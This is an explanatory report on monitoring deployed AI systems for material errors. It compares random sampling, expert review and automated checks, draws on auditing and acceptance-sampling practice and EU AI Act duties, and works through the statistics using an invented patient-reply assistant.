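# Monitoring deployed AI systems with sampling, expert review and automated checks

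## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves once people use it for real work. Companies, hospitals and public agencies now run systems that produce far more text, code and decisions than their staff can read. Most of these outputs are sound, but some contain errors, and a few of the errors are serious enough to require action, such as correcting a record, telephoning a patient or switching the system off. A *material deviation* is a departure from intended behaviour, either in one output or in a rate across many outputs, that is large or serious enough to require action. The practical problem is to find material deviations when nobody can inspect every output.

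The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report defines monitoring as "any type of measurement", continuous or not, of a system and the components that interact with it directly during the post-deployment period, which begins when the system goes into at least partial working operation. This definition excludes wider measurements, such as a technology's effect on the economy, but it is broad enough to include both a nurse who reads fifty transcripts a month and a program that scores every output within a second. The report sorts monitoring by its target into functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The search for errors in outputs falls mostly under functionality, which concerns whether the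 system continues to work as intended.

### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Developers' tests before release are useful, but they only show what one version of a system did with one set of inputs. The version, the inputs and the system's behavior can all be different in use.

Real users leave out information and word their requests differently from the people who write tests. *RealSWE* (2026) compared seven coding models on a benchmark's original problem statements and on requests worded more like those of real users. All seven solved fewer tasks with the realistic requests, and one model rose from fourth place to second, so the original ranking was a poor guide to which model to buy.

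In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and a newer model may ask better questions, but patients will presumably still send incomplete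 messages.

Chat services may also add a user's stored memories or search history to the question the model receives, which a standard test does not. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste fixed questions into their own accounts, and put the same questions to the underlying models with no history attached. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. Varied recommendations are not errors, but on one medical exam question, users' accounts returned all four possible answers, three of them wrong. The researchers had deliberately picked questions on which the models already gave varying answers, so this case shows that the effect exists but is little evidence of how common it is.

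The same input can produce different outputs. Language models usually pick each next word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely word and so repeat itself exactly, but in practice its outputs still vary somewhat. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for one small commercial model and 9% for an open one. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gives the usual explanation that hardware rounds its arithmetic slightly differently from run to run, which can change one word and therefore the text that follows. Much of this variation is harmless rewording. Still, passing a test once shows only that a system can pass, and a test that runs each case once will probably miss a fault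 that appears in one run in a thousand.

Finally, the system changes after release, sometimes without its operator's knowledge. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug, which sent requests to the wrong type of server, affected about 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change elsewhere. The company's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A business that had built a product on these models could have received worse answers in August than in July without changing anything itself.

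Something similar happened the following spring to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, attributes the problems to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. The deletion bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. In both years, user complaints led to the fixes. These are a company's accounts of its own failures and don't show how often such failures happen, but they are evidence that monitoring is needed even after careful testing.

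### Three ways of looking

Organisations have broadly three methods for finding bad outputs, and most real arrangements mix them.

The simplest way to monitor a deployed AI system is to have people check a sample of its outputs. Reviewers draw outputs at random, typically a few percent or less, and read them against a written standard, usually hours or weeks after the system produced them. They do not have to be specialists if the standard is clear. They can recognise whatever a careful reader would notice, including kinds of error that nobody anticipated, and because the sample is random, its error rate is an estimate of the rate across all outputs. A sample will usually miss a particular rare error, because reviewers probably won't draw an output that contains it.

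Even careful readers miss some errors if they lack the training or the facts, so an organisation also needs domain experts such as physicians, lawyers or engineers. These experts are scarce and expensive, so they review few outputs, and a hard one may take them minutes or days. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note. The software drafted 7,545 notes in two months, and the physicians assessed 356 of them (4.7%), a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. The most common fault was an omission, found in 18% of the assessed notes. A reader can't see from the note alone that a fact is missing, but these physicians could notice because they had been at the consultation. They were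 also volunteers judging notes from their own clinics, and most assessed fewer notes than the project had asked for, so the percentages may not hold for the software in general.

Software, by contrast, can check every output at low cost and return results almost at once, usually as a *flag*, a mark that singles the output out for attention. An automated check may be a fixed rule (reject any dose above a limit), a statistical test, a classifier trained on past errors, or an *AI judge*, which is a language model instructed to score or classify another system's outputs. A fixed rule catches only the problems its author thought of. An AI judge can catch a wider range of errors, but it may lack the facts needed to recognize one, and it can repeat the same mistake across all the outputs it checks.

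One way to combine the methods is to have software screen everything and people review whatever it flags. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends roughly this for healthcare, with periodic human calibration of the AI judge. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions, and one participant in their workshops asked for "the Goldilocks" between automated testing and human probing. Drawing on three workshops with over 250 participants and on 87 papers, they describe validated methods as "nascent". This finding reflects what practitioners and researchers say they lack, and the document does not test any method.

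Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, 78 of which present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report an evaluation offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report one in live production. For generative AI, the evidence consists largely of practitioner writing and vendors' claims. A method without a published evaluation may still work well, but an organisation choosing a monitoring method today will often have to measure its performance itself.

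### Before or after the output takes effect

Any of the methods can be used before or after an output takes effect. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, for example by stopping a reply from going out or a payment from leaving the account. However, every output has to wait for the check, and each false alarm delays an output that was fine. Checking afterwards can be slow and thorough, but it can only limit the damage from the output being checked. It is more useful for measuring how often errors happen and whether the earlier check is working.

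Automated checks are well suited to early monitoring because they are fast. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes classifiers that score a user's prompt or a model's output for harmfulness, and monitors that check the output while the model is still generating it. Early checks matter more for AI agents, which take actions such as editing files or sending orders, because some actions cannot be undone.

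People can also fill the early position, though it is hard to know how well they do it. In the Davis pilot, each physician was supposed to review and correct the draft before approving it. The software's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and in 143 of them (14.9%) the physician had changed nothing. Those drafts may have been correct, or some physicians may not have read them closely. The editing data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a later check on a sample of the approved notes could.

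### How to describe a check's errors

A few measures describe how well a reviewer or automated check performs. In a hypothetical example, a check runs on 1,000 outputs, and someone also determines the correct verdict for each one.

| | Really an error | Really sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that contain the error: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
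- The *catch rate* is the share of real errors that the check finds: 40 of 50, or 80%. The research literature also uses the names recall and sensitivity.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the check wrongly flags: 95 of 950, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that really contain an error: 40 of 135, or about 30%.

People often confuse the catch rate with precision. The catch rate is the 40 correctly flagged errors divided by all the errors, while precision is the same 40 divided by all the flags. This check finds four in five errors, but seven in ten of its flags are false. Sound outputs outnumber errors by 19 to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false flags. If errors became rarer and the check stayed the same, precision would fall further.

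The columns depend on a *reference label*, the judgement that counts as correct when somebody scores an output. It usually comes from one or more qualified people, so its quality depends on their judgement. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, three doctors had to agree unanimously on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others drew up the lists of relevant conditions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a language model that labels sampled content for rule violations. The system's operators compare the model's labels with the majority vote of three people, and publish the resulting figure only if the differences stay within set tolerances. The majority vote itself differed measurably from a single human review. Some apparent errors in a check may therefore be errors in the reference label.

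In live use, most outputs never receive a reference label. Reviewers tend to look at the outputs that the check flagged, which fills in the top row of the table and gives the precision. Calculating the catch rate also requires the bottom row, which stays empty unless someone reviews outputs that the check passed.

### An invented example: replies to patients

The calculations from here on use one invented example in a real setting, where language models draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of such models, published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians edited nearly all drafts before sending them.

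In the example, a health service uses an assistant that drafts replies to patients. The service has to decide which drafts a clinician should read, and when. An ordinary error might be a wrong clinic address or a muddled explanation of a form. A dangerous error could lead to serious injury, such as telling someone with stroke symptoms to wait for a routine appointment.

| Quantity (all figures invented) | Value |
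|---|---|
| Drafts per month | 100,000 |
| Ordinary errors | 2% of drafts |
| Dangerous errors | 1 in 5,000 drafts (20 a month) |
| One check by a clinician | $4 |
| One automated check | $0.01 |
| One missed dangerous error, on average | $50,000 |

The rate of dangerous errors is deliberately low because the three methods differ most when errors are rare and serious. Real rates may be much higher. In the Davis pilot, physicians judged that 19 of the 356 notes they assessed (5.3%) contained an error that posed a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected.

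## Deciding which deviations matter and what a miss costs

Before anyone looks for errors, the organisation has to decide what counts as an error and which errors are worth acting on. Otherwise, reviewers will probably each decide in their own way, and nobody will be able to compare their counts.

### Turning intended behaviour into something checkable

An aim such as "the assistant should give patients safe advice" is too vague for the health service to check, because two nurses could read the same draft and disagree about whether it was safe. The service first has to choose the unit that a reviewer will judge.

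| Unit | What the reviewer judges | An error that becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One drafted reply | The draft gives the wrong clinic address |
| Decision | One choice within a reply, such as how soon the patient needs to be seen | The draft is polite and accurate but treats an emergency as routine |
| Conversation | All the messages between a patient and the assistant | The patient mentions a blood thinner on Monday, and Thursday's draft recommends ibuprofen |
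| Trajectory | Every step an AI agent takes on one task, including its use of other software | The draft confirms an appointment that the agent never managed to book |

Larger units reveal more, but they take longer to read, and a reviewer who finds a fault in a long trajectory may struggle to tell which step caused it. The choice of unit also changes the error rate. If the 100,000 monthly drafts belong to 25,000 conversations, and each of the 20 dangerous errors falls in a different conversation, the rate is 1 in 5,000 drafts but 1 in 1,250 conversations. A service that switched from counting drafts to counting conversations would therefore appear four times as dangerous, even if its errors had not changed.

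Next, the service writes the expected behaviour as a statement that a reviewer can check with a yes or no, such as "If the patient mentions a symptom on the emergency list, the draft begins by telling them to call an ambulance." The written standard also has to specify what a draft must include, since omissions were the most common fault in the Davis clinic notes, and what the assistant should do when a patient leaves out something important (usually ask). It should list the records that a reviewer may open, because a draft that tells a patient to keep taking a tablet looks fine to someone who can't see that the doctor stopped it last week. Some cases will still be unclear, and reviewers will guess unless they have an "unclear" option that sends the draft to a clinician.

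Numerical measures need similar care. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of an insulin pump in its guide to monitoring high-risk systems. A blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL is a useful indicator only once somebody has set an acceptable range (70 to 99 in the guide) and worked out what a reading outside it means for the patient.

### Three kinds of material deviation

A material deviation can be one grave event, a rate above a limit, or a change from an earlier rate. Establishing each kind requires different evidence. AESIA's guide contains invented examples that fit each kind.

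The guide rates a single unauthorised change to a system's files as highly important. One confirmed case is enough evidence of a grave event like this, however rare such cases are. In the patient service, one draft that tells a person with stroke symptoms to wait requires action. But if staff read a random 1% of drafts, they will come across one of the 20 monthly dangerous errors only about once every five months. Finding grave events therefore requires searching all the outputs, or at least those where such events are most likely.

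The guide gives 0% to 10% as an example tolerance for the share of wrong predictions. One wrong prediction is very weak evidence that a system has exceeded 10%. The organisation needs to estimate the rate, normally from a random sample large enough to distinguish an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one. Serious events can also occur while the overall rate is acceptable. If the patient assistant drafted 20 dangerous replies in a month, it would still be well within a 10% tolerance.

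A change can matter even when the rate stays within its limit. In another of the guide's examples, a system scores 99.8%, then 99.6%, then 99.2% on successive accuracy tests, against a minimum of 98%. It passes every test, but its error rate has quadrupled. To detect this, the organisation needs at least two measurements that use the same definition of an error on a similar mix of cases, and the guide sensibly recommends keeping a history of results. It does not give the number of cases in each test, which greatly affects how likely the decline is to be real. With 1,000 cases per test, the errors would number 2, 4 and 8, which chance alone could produce. With 10,000 cases, they would number 20, 40 and 80, and the decline would almost certainly be real.

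### Materiality in financial auditing

Auditors have a similar problem, because they have to judge a company's accounts without inspecting every transaction. In *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010), the international auditing standards board (IAASB) treats an error as material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The standard is still in use, and the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, updated its own edition, *ISA (UK) 320*, in September 2025.

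Auditors usually start with the size of an error. The IAASB gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, but leaves the percentage to the auditor's judgement. At 5%, a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $10 million would have a limit of $500,000.

An error below the limit can still be material because of its nature. The companion standard, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), lists circumstances that may make it material, such as when the error hides a change in the earnings trend, breaches the terms of a loan or increases managers' bonuses.

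Small errors also accumulate. Sixty errors of $10,000 come to $600,000, which is over the manufacturer's limit even though each one is far below it. Auditors therefore keep a running list of every error they find, except those that are "clearly trivial". Under the FRC's test, a clearly trivial error must be of a wholly different order of magnitude or nature from a material one, and must not matter even in combination with others. If the auditor is unsure, the error goes on the list.

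Finally, auditors set a figure called *performance materiality* below the overall limit, to leave room for errors they haven't found. The manufacturer's auditor might plan the work around $350,000 rather than $500,000. The IAASB gives no formula for the gap, which depends partly on the errors auditors found in earlier years.

Much of this applies to AI systems. A health service that will accept ordinary errors in at most 3% of drafts could start investigating at 2.5%, because its reviewers miss some errors and its sample may happen to contain too few of the faulty drafts. If staff log every error that isn't trivial, someone can notice that forty drafts contain the same wrong telephone number. The FRC warns that an error may not be isolated if it came from a breakdown in a company's controls or from an assumption the company has applied widely. An error caused by a faulty instruction to a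 language model may not be isolated either. The FRC also warns that if a company materially overstates its revenue, the accounts are wrong even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves the profit unchanged. Similarly, 500 excellent replies do not make up for a dangerous one.

Harms are harder to add up than money. Someone could assign dollar values to wrong addresses and missed strokes and add them together, but the total would depend heavily on who chose the values, and a low total could include a death. Auditors face a milder version of this problem with errors that matter because of their nature. The FRC accepts that auditors cannot add these errors up, and asks them to judge the errors both individually and together.

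Two other differences are easier to overlook. Auditors consider the needs of users as a group and not the effect of an error on particular individuals, whereas a health service is responsible for each patient. The IAASB also concedes that auditors cannot practicably design procedures to detect errors that are material solely because of their nature, so they evaluate these errors if they come across them. A dangerous reply is this kind of error, since it is one item among 100,000 and matters only because of its content. A monitoring programme that copied auditing closely would probably track error rates well but catch grave errors only by chance.

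### What a miss and a false alarm cost

The cost of missing an error depends on several things:

- How severe the harm could be. A wrong address may waste a patient's afternoon, while an untreated stroke can leave someone permanently disabled.
- Whether anyone can reverse it. The service can send a form again, but it can't undo brain damage.
- How long the harm takes to arrive. If a draft gives the wrong date for a blood test in six weeks' time, a check next week still helps. For a stroke, a check next week is useless.
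- Whether the user would notice. A patient who arrives at the wrong clinic will probably telephone. A patient whose chest pain the assistant has put down to indigestion may simply believe it.
- How many cases share one cause. A slip that occurs once costs whatever that one case costs, but a fault in the system goes on producing cases until someone fixes it.

The last of these can outweigh the rest. Suppose an update to the assistant introduces a fault that causes one extra dangerous draft a day, and each costs $50,000. Finding the fault after three days rather than thirty avoids 27 more such drafts, or $1.35 million. Catching the first dangerous draft is therefore worth much more to the service than $50,000, provided somebody looks for the cause instead of just correcting the draft.

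The $50,000 is an average, and individual missed errors could cost much more or much less. Many patients would ignore bad advice and call an ambulance anyway. If 19 of 20 missed errors ended harmlessly and the other cost $1 million, the average would still be $50,000. A service with only a few months of experience could easily see no harm and conclude that the errors cost little.

False alarms cost money too, because each check takes $4 of staff time in the example. If an automated check wrongly flagged 10% of sound drafts, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 false flags each month, at a cost of $40,000. This is less than the average cost of one missed dangerous error, but false alarms also cause other problems. They delay replies, some of which are urgent. A clinician may "correct" a draft that was right. Reviewers who see mostly false flags may start to approve flagged drafts without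 much thought, including the bad ones.

The harm from a false alarm also depends heavily on how the organisation responds. The service can tolerate many false alarms if a flag only means that a clinician reads the draft. It can tolerate very few if an alarm means switching off the assistant, since staff would then have to write 100,000 replies a month themselves.

### Severity classes for the patient messages

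A severity table assigns a response to each kind of error in advance. The example service could use the following table, whose percentages are invented, like the other figures.

| Class | Example | Response to one case | Response to a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Tells a patient with stroke symptoms to wait for a routine appointment | Stop the draft, or telephone the patient at once if it has gone out. Find the cause and any other drafts it affected | None needed, since one case is enough to act on |
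| Ordinary | Gives the wrong clinic address | Correct it within one working day and log it | Investigate above 2.5% of drafts or after a clear rise. Restrict the assistant above 3% |
| Trivial | Misspells a word without changing the meaning | None | None |
| Unclear | Recommends a remedy that may not suit this patient | Send it to a clinician the same day, who assigns it to another class | Rewrite the standard if many drafts end up here |

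Reviewers should classify an error by the harm that could plausibly have followed, whether or not it did. If they go by the outcome, they will class a dangerous draft as ordinary whenever the patient happens to escape harm, and the service will learn nothing from it. Context also matters, since a wrong address is an ordinary error in a message about a flu jab but could be a dangerous one in a message about an urgent cancer scan.

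The service should also define the error classes before it sees the results. A manager who already knows that 3.4% of drafts contained an ordinary error has an incentive to reclassify some of those errors as trivial.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of this work a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The examples in AESIA's guide are a smart insulin pump and software that helps a company decide on promotions. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must write a monitoring plan and set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks. It must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and use them to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must tell the provider about incidents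 and abnormal behaviour. If the assistant in the example were high-risk, a health service that bought it would be a deployer, and one that built its own would probably be a provider.

Article 73 requires providers to promptly report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise the market, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of this duty. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary of the draft, gives death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment as serious incidents. A rise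 in wrong clinic addresses from 2% to 4% would presumably not qualify, although a provider's monitoring under Article 72 ought to detect it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as decisions on promotion, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

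The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. The new timetable does not mention them, which leaves them on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, accordingly treats both duties as applying from that date to products in Section A of Annex I. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, because the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. Under the amended Article 111, the Act, apart from its prohibitions, covers a high-risk system released before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise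 describes August 2026 as no longer the start of the full high-risk regime. The later dates therefore seem the better guide to when most providers will have to comply, but the text does not fully settle the matter.

### How far official guidance specifies methods

The same regulation gives providers more freedom over how they monitor. The Commission was due to impose a standard template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the European Union has withdrawn the Commission's power to do so. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

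Until then, AESIA's guide of December 2025 is among the more detailed official documents, though it isn't binding and still gives the old deadline for the template. It recommends continuous monitoring with automatic alerts and regular manual assessments. It notes that the true error rate is often unavailable in real time. For example, nobody knows whether a promotion was a good decision until the employee has spent some time in the job. For such cases it suggests a control sample, in which the personnel department assesses some employees by the old procedure and compares its decisions with the system's. In the patient service, clinicians could answer some messages without seeing the assistant's draft. The guide lists dozens of indicators with example ranges, but it doesn't give a sample size, a fixed interval between assessments or a way to tell a real change from chance.

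*Statement 38* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, from the Digital Transformation Agency, contains twelve criteria for monitoring after deployment. Agencies must test periodically, make sure operators know when and how to intervene, and give people channels to report problems or contest outcomes. They should also look for missing data, for instance by checking whether some demographic groups are not using the system. They must monitor performance and drift "as per pre-defined metrics", which leaves the choice of metrics, methods and sample sizes to them.

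This is consistent with what Rao and colleagues heard at their workshops in the United States, where practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods and the best frequency for monitoring remained an open question. An agency that read ten outputs a month against a predefined metric could arguably meet the Australian criterion on performance, but it would learn almost nothing about an error that occurs once in 5,000 outputs.

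## Checking a random sample

The number of outputs an organisation needs to read depends on how common the error is and how precisely it wants to know the error rate. Statisticians worked out most of the formulas for this long ago, to check factory goods and company accounts. The same formulas work for a language model's drafts if the people who draw and label the sample follow a few rules.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

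The health service first has to define the population, which is the full set of outputs the result should describe. For October, it could choose every draft the assistant wrote, or every reply patients received after clinicians had edited the drafts. The error rate among drafts measures how often the assistant makes errors, while the rate among replies measures how often errors reach patients, and the two could differ a lot. Social media companies have a similar choice between what users post and what users see. Facebook (2019) chose to sample views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view.

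Next, a random number generator picks drafts from a complete log, giving each the same chance. The first 400 drafts of the month are not a random sample, and neither are the 400 that staff found time to read. Complaints are also a poor substitute for a random sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates the share of views going to rule-breaking content. Across policies, this share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, and the researchers point out that some users don't report content they were looking for. Similarly, patients are unlikely to complain about bad advice they believe.

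Reviewers then label each draft against the written standard, without seeing the results of any automated checks. A reviewer who knows that software has passed a draft may read it less carefully, and the service would then lose its independent evidence of whether the software works.

Finally, the service divides the number of errors by the number of drafts in the sample and reports the result with a margin of error.

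### How precise the estimate is

Suppose reviewers read 400 drafts and find ordinary errors in eight, or 2%. Another 400 drafts from the same month might have contained five errors or twelve. If staff pick each draft independently, the number of errors follows what statisticians call a binomial distribution, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

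where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of drafts. With p = 0.02 and n = 400, the second term is 0.014, so the estimate is 2% give or take 1.4 percentage points. If the service drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate.

The approximation is rough when a sample contains only a few errors. An exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives about 0.9% to 3.9% for eight errors in 400. With either method, the service can't tell whether the error rate is below the 2.5% at which it investigates or above the 3% at which it restricts the assistant. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires four times as many drafts. Narrowing it to half a percentage point takes about 3,000 drafts, which cost $12,000 to check at $4 each.

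The formula does not include the total number of drafts, so a random sample of 400 has practically the same margin whether it comes from 100,000 drafts or 10 million. The margin shrinks noticeably only when the sample is a large part of the population. If the service produced 1,000 drafts a month, a sample of 400 would have a margin of 1.1 points instead of 1.4.

A policy to "review 1% of outputs" is hard to evaluate without knowing the volume. For a clinic with 5,000 drafts a month, 1% is 50 drafts. If 2% of all drafts contain an ordinary error, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains none. For a service with 10 million drafts, 1% is 100,000, far more than it needs to estimate that rate. Each fraction of a percentage point matters more for the larger service, though, because 1.4% of its output is 140,000 drafts.

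### The chance of seeing a rare error

If a share p of drafts contains some kind of error, each randomly drawn draft has a chance of 1 − p of not containing it. The chance that all n drafts lack the error is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the dangerous errors in the example, p is 1 in 5,000. A sample of 400 then has a 7.7% chance of containing one.

| Share of drafts with the error | 400 drafts ($1,600) | 3,000 drafts ($12,000) | 15,000 drafts ($60,000) |
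|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8% | 45% | 95% |

The service would need to read about 15,000 drafts a month for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one. This slightly overstates the work, because the formula assumes that staff could draw the same draft twice. If exactly 20 of the 100,000 drafts are dangerous and staff draw each draft at most once, they would still need to read about 14,000, or 14% of the assistant's output.

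Finding no dangerous drafts in a sample of 400 is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The highest error rate reasonably compatible with that result is the rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing no dangerous drafts. For an error rate p and a sample of n drafts, that chance is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For n = 400, the upper bound is 0.75%, or 750 dangerous drafts a month. The real number in the example is 20, but the reviewer can't tell that from the sample, which would probably also contain no dangerous drafts if the number were 50.

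Finding one dangerous draft is also much easier than estimating how many there are. A sample of 15,000 drafts would contain three dangerous ones on average. If reviewers found exactly three, the 95% interval for the monthly total would run from about 5 to about 55. That would confirm a problem, but one month's sample could hardly show whether a new version of the assistant had halved the number of dangerous drafts.

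### Earlier answers from factories and auditors

A factory that buys 100,000 screws must decide whether to accept the delivery, which does not necessarily require knowing what share of the screws is faulty. In *acceptance sampling*, inspectors draw a fixed number of items from a batch and accept the batch if no more than a set number of them are faulty.

ISO 2859 is the international standard for this kind of inspection. Inspectors choose an *acceptance quality limit*, which is the worst average error rate they will tolerate over a long series of batches. They use this limit and the batch size to look up how many items to sample and how many of those can be faulty before the batch fails. At the usual level of inspection, a batch of 10,000 typically calls for 200 items and a batch of 100,000 for 500, so the sample grows much more slowly than the batch. If two of five successive batches fail,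 inspectors switch to a stricter plan.

Any such plan will sometimes fail a good batch or pass a bad one. An *operating characteristic curve* shows the chance of passing at each possible true error rate. The health service could treat each month's drafts as a batch and its 2.5% threshold as the limit. The batch would then pass if reviewers found no more than 10 ordinary errors in 400 drafts, or no more than 40 in 1,600.

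| True rate of ordinary errors | Chance of passing, 400 drafts | Chance of passing, 1,600 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 82% | 93% |
| 3% | 34% | 13% |
| 4% | 7% | under 1% |

With 400 drafts, the service would open a needless investigation in nearly one in five normal months and would fail to investigate about a third of months at 3%. Reading 1,600 drafts instead would cost another $4,800 a month and make both mistakes much less common. A curve like this is probably more useful to a manager than a confidence interval because it shows in advance how often the planned decision will be wrong.

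A strict rule does not make up for a small sample when errors are rare. Under the strictest rule available, a month would fail if the sample of 400 contained a single dangerous draft. A month with 20 dangerous drafts in total would still pass 92% of the time.

The analogy with factories is weaker when a batch fails. A factory can send the screws back or inspect every one, but most of the month's replies will already have reached patients. The only options left are to investigate, restrict future drafts and search for the replies that need correcting.

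Auditors use a similar method, *attribute sampling*, to test whether a company follows its own controls, such as having a manager approve each payment. The international auditing standard on sampling, ISA 530, requires the auditor to set a tolerable rate of deviation and choose a sample large enough to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, but it leaves the numbers to the auditor. If the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor wants 95% confidence, 59 payments with no missing approvals are enough, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. One missing approval raises the upper bound on the deviation rate to about 8%, and the auditor can no longer rely on the control without further work. To allow for one missing approval, the auditor would have had to plan for 93 payments.

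ISA 530 also allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly, unrepresentative of the population, only in extremely rare circumstances and after extra work has made them highly certain that it is one. AI developers could use the same rule. If a strange error occurred only once in the month, a sample of 400 had a 1 in 250 chance of including it, yet when a reviewer finds such an error, someone will probably call it a one-off.

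### Errors that come in clusters

The binomial formula assumes that staff draw each draft separately. Drawing whole conversations is often more convenient, because a reviewer may have to read the patient's earlier messages anyway. However, drafts in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If the assistant misunderstands which tablets a patient takes, it will probably repeat the mistake in its next reply. Four drafts from one conversation therefore contain less information than four drafts from different conversations.

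Statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. For clusters of equal size it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of drafts in each cluster and ρ measures how strongly the errors within a cluster go together. It is 0 if they are no more alike than drafts picked at random and 1 if a conversation's drafts are always all wrong or all sound. Suppose the service draws 100 conversations of four drafts each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 2.5, so the 400 drafts are worth only 160 independent ones, and the margin grows from 1.4 points to 2.2. An analyst who used the ordinary formula would report a precision that the sample didn't have.

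If staff draw individual drafts at random from the whole month, clustered errors do not make the estimate for that month less accurate. Suppose a faulty update produces 600 wrong addresses on the afternoon of the 20th. A random sample of 400 drafts from the month has a 91% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample from only the first week would include none.

Because errors can share a cause, good results in one month are also limited evidence about the next. Staff may have read thousands of drafts in October without finding a dangerous error, but those drafts contain no information about a fault introduced by an update in November.

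### Outputs missing from the log

Reviewers can sample only the outputs in the logs, which may omit requests that timed out, conversations that users deleted or messages from a clinic that runs older software. The missing outputs may well have more errors than the rest, since whatever kept them out of the logs may also have affected their content.

Suppose 5% of drafts are missing from the log, and 20% of the missing drafts contain an ordinary error, compared with 2% of the logged ones. The true error rate is 2.9%, but a random sample from the log will give an estimate of about 2%. Reading more logged drafts makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the missing ones. If the service knows nothing about the missing drafts, it can conclude only that the overall rate is between 1.9% (if none of them contains an error) and 6.9% (if all of them do), before allowing for sampling error.

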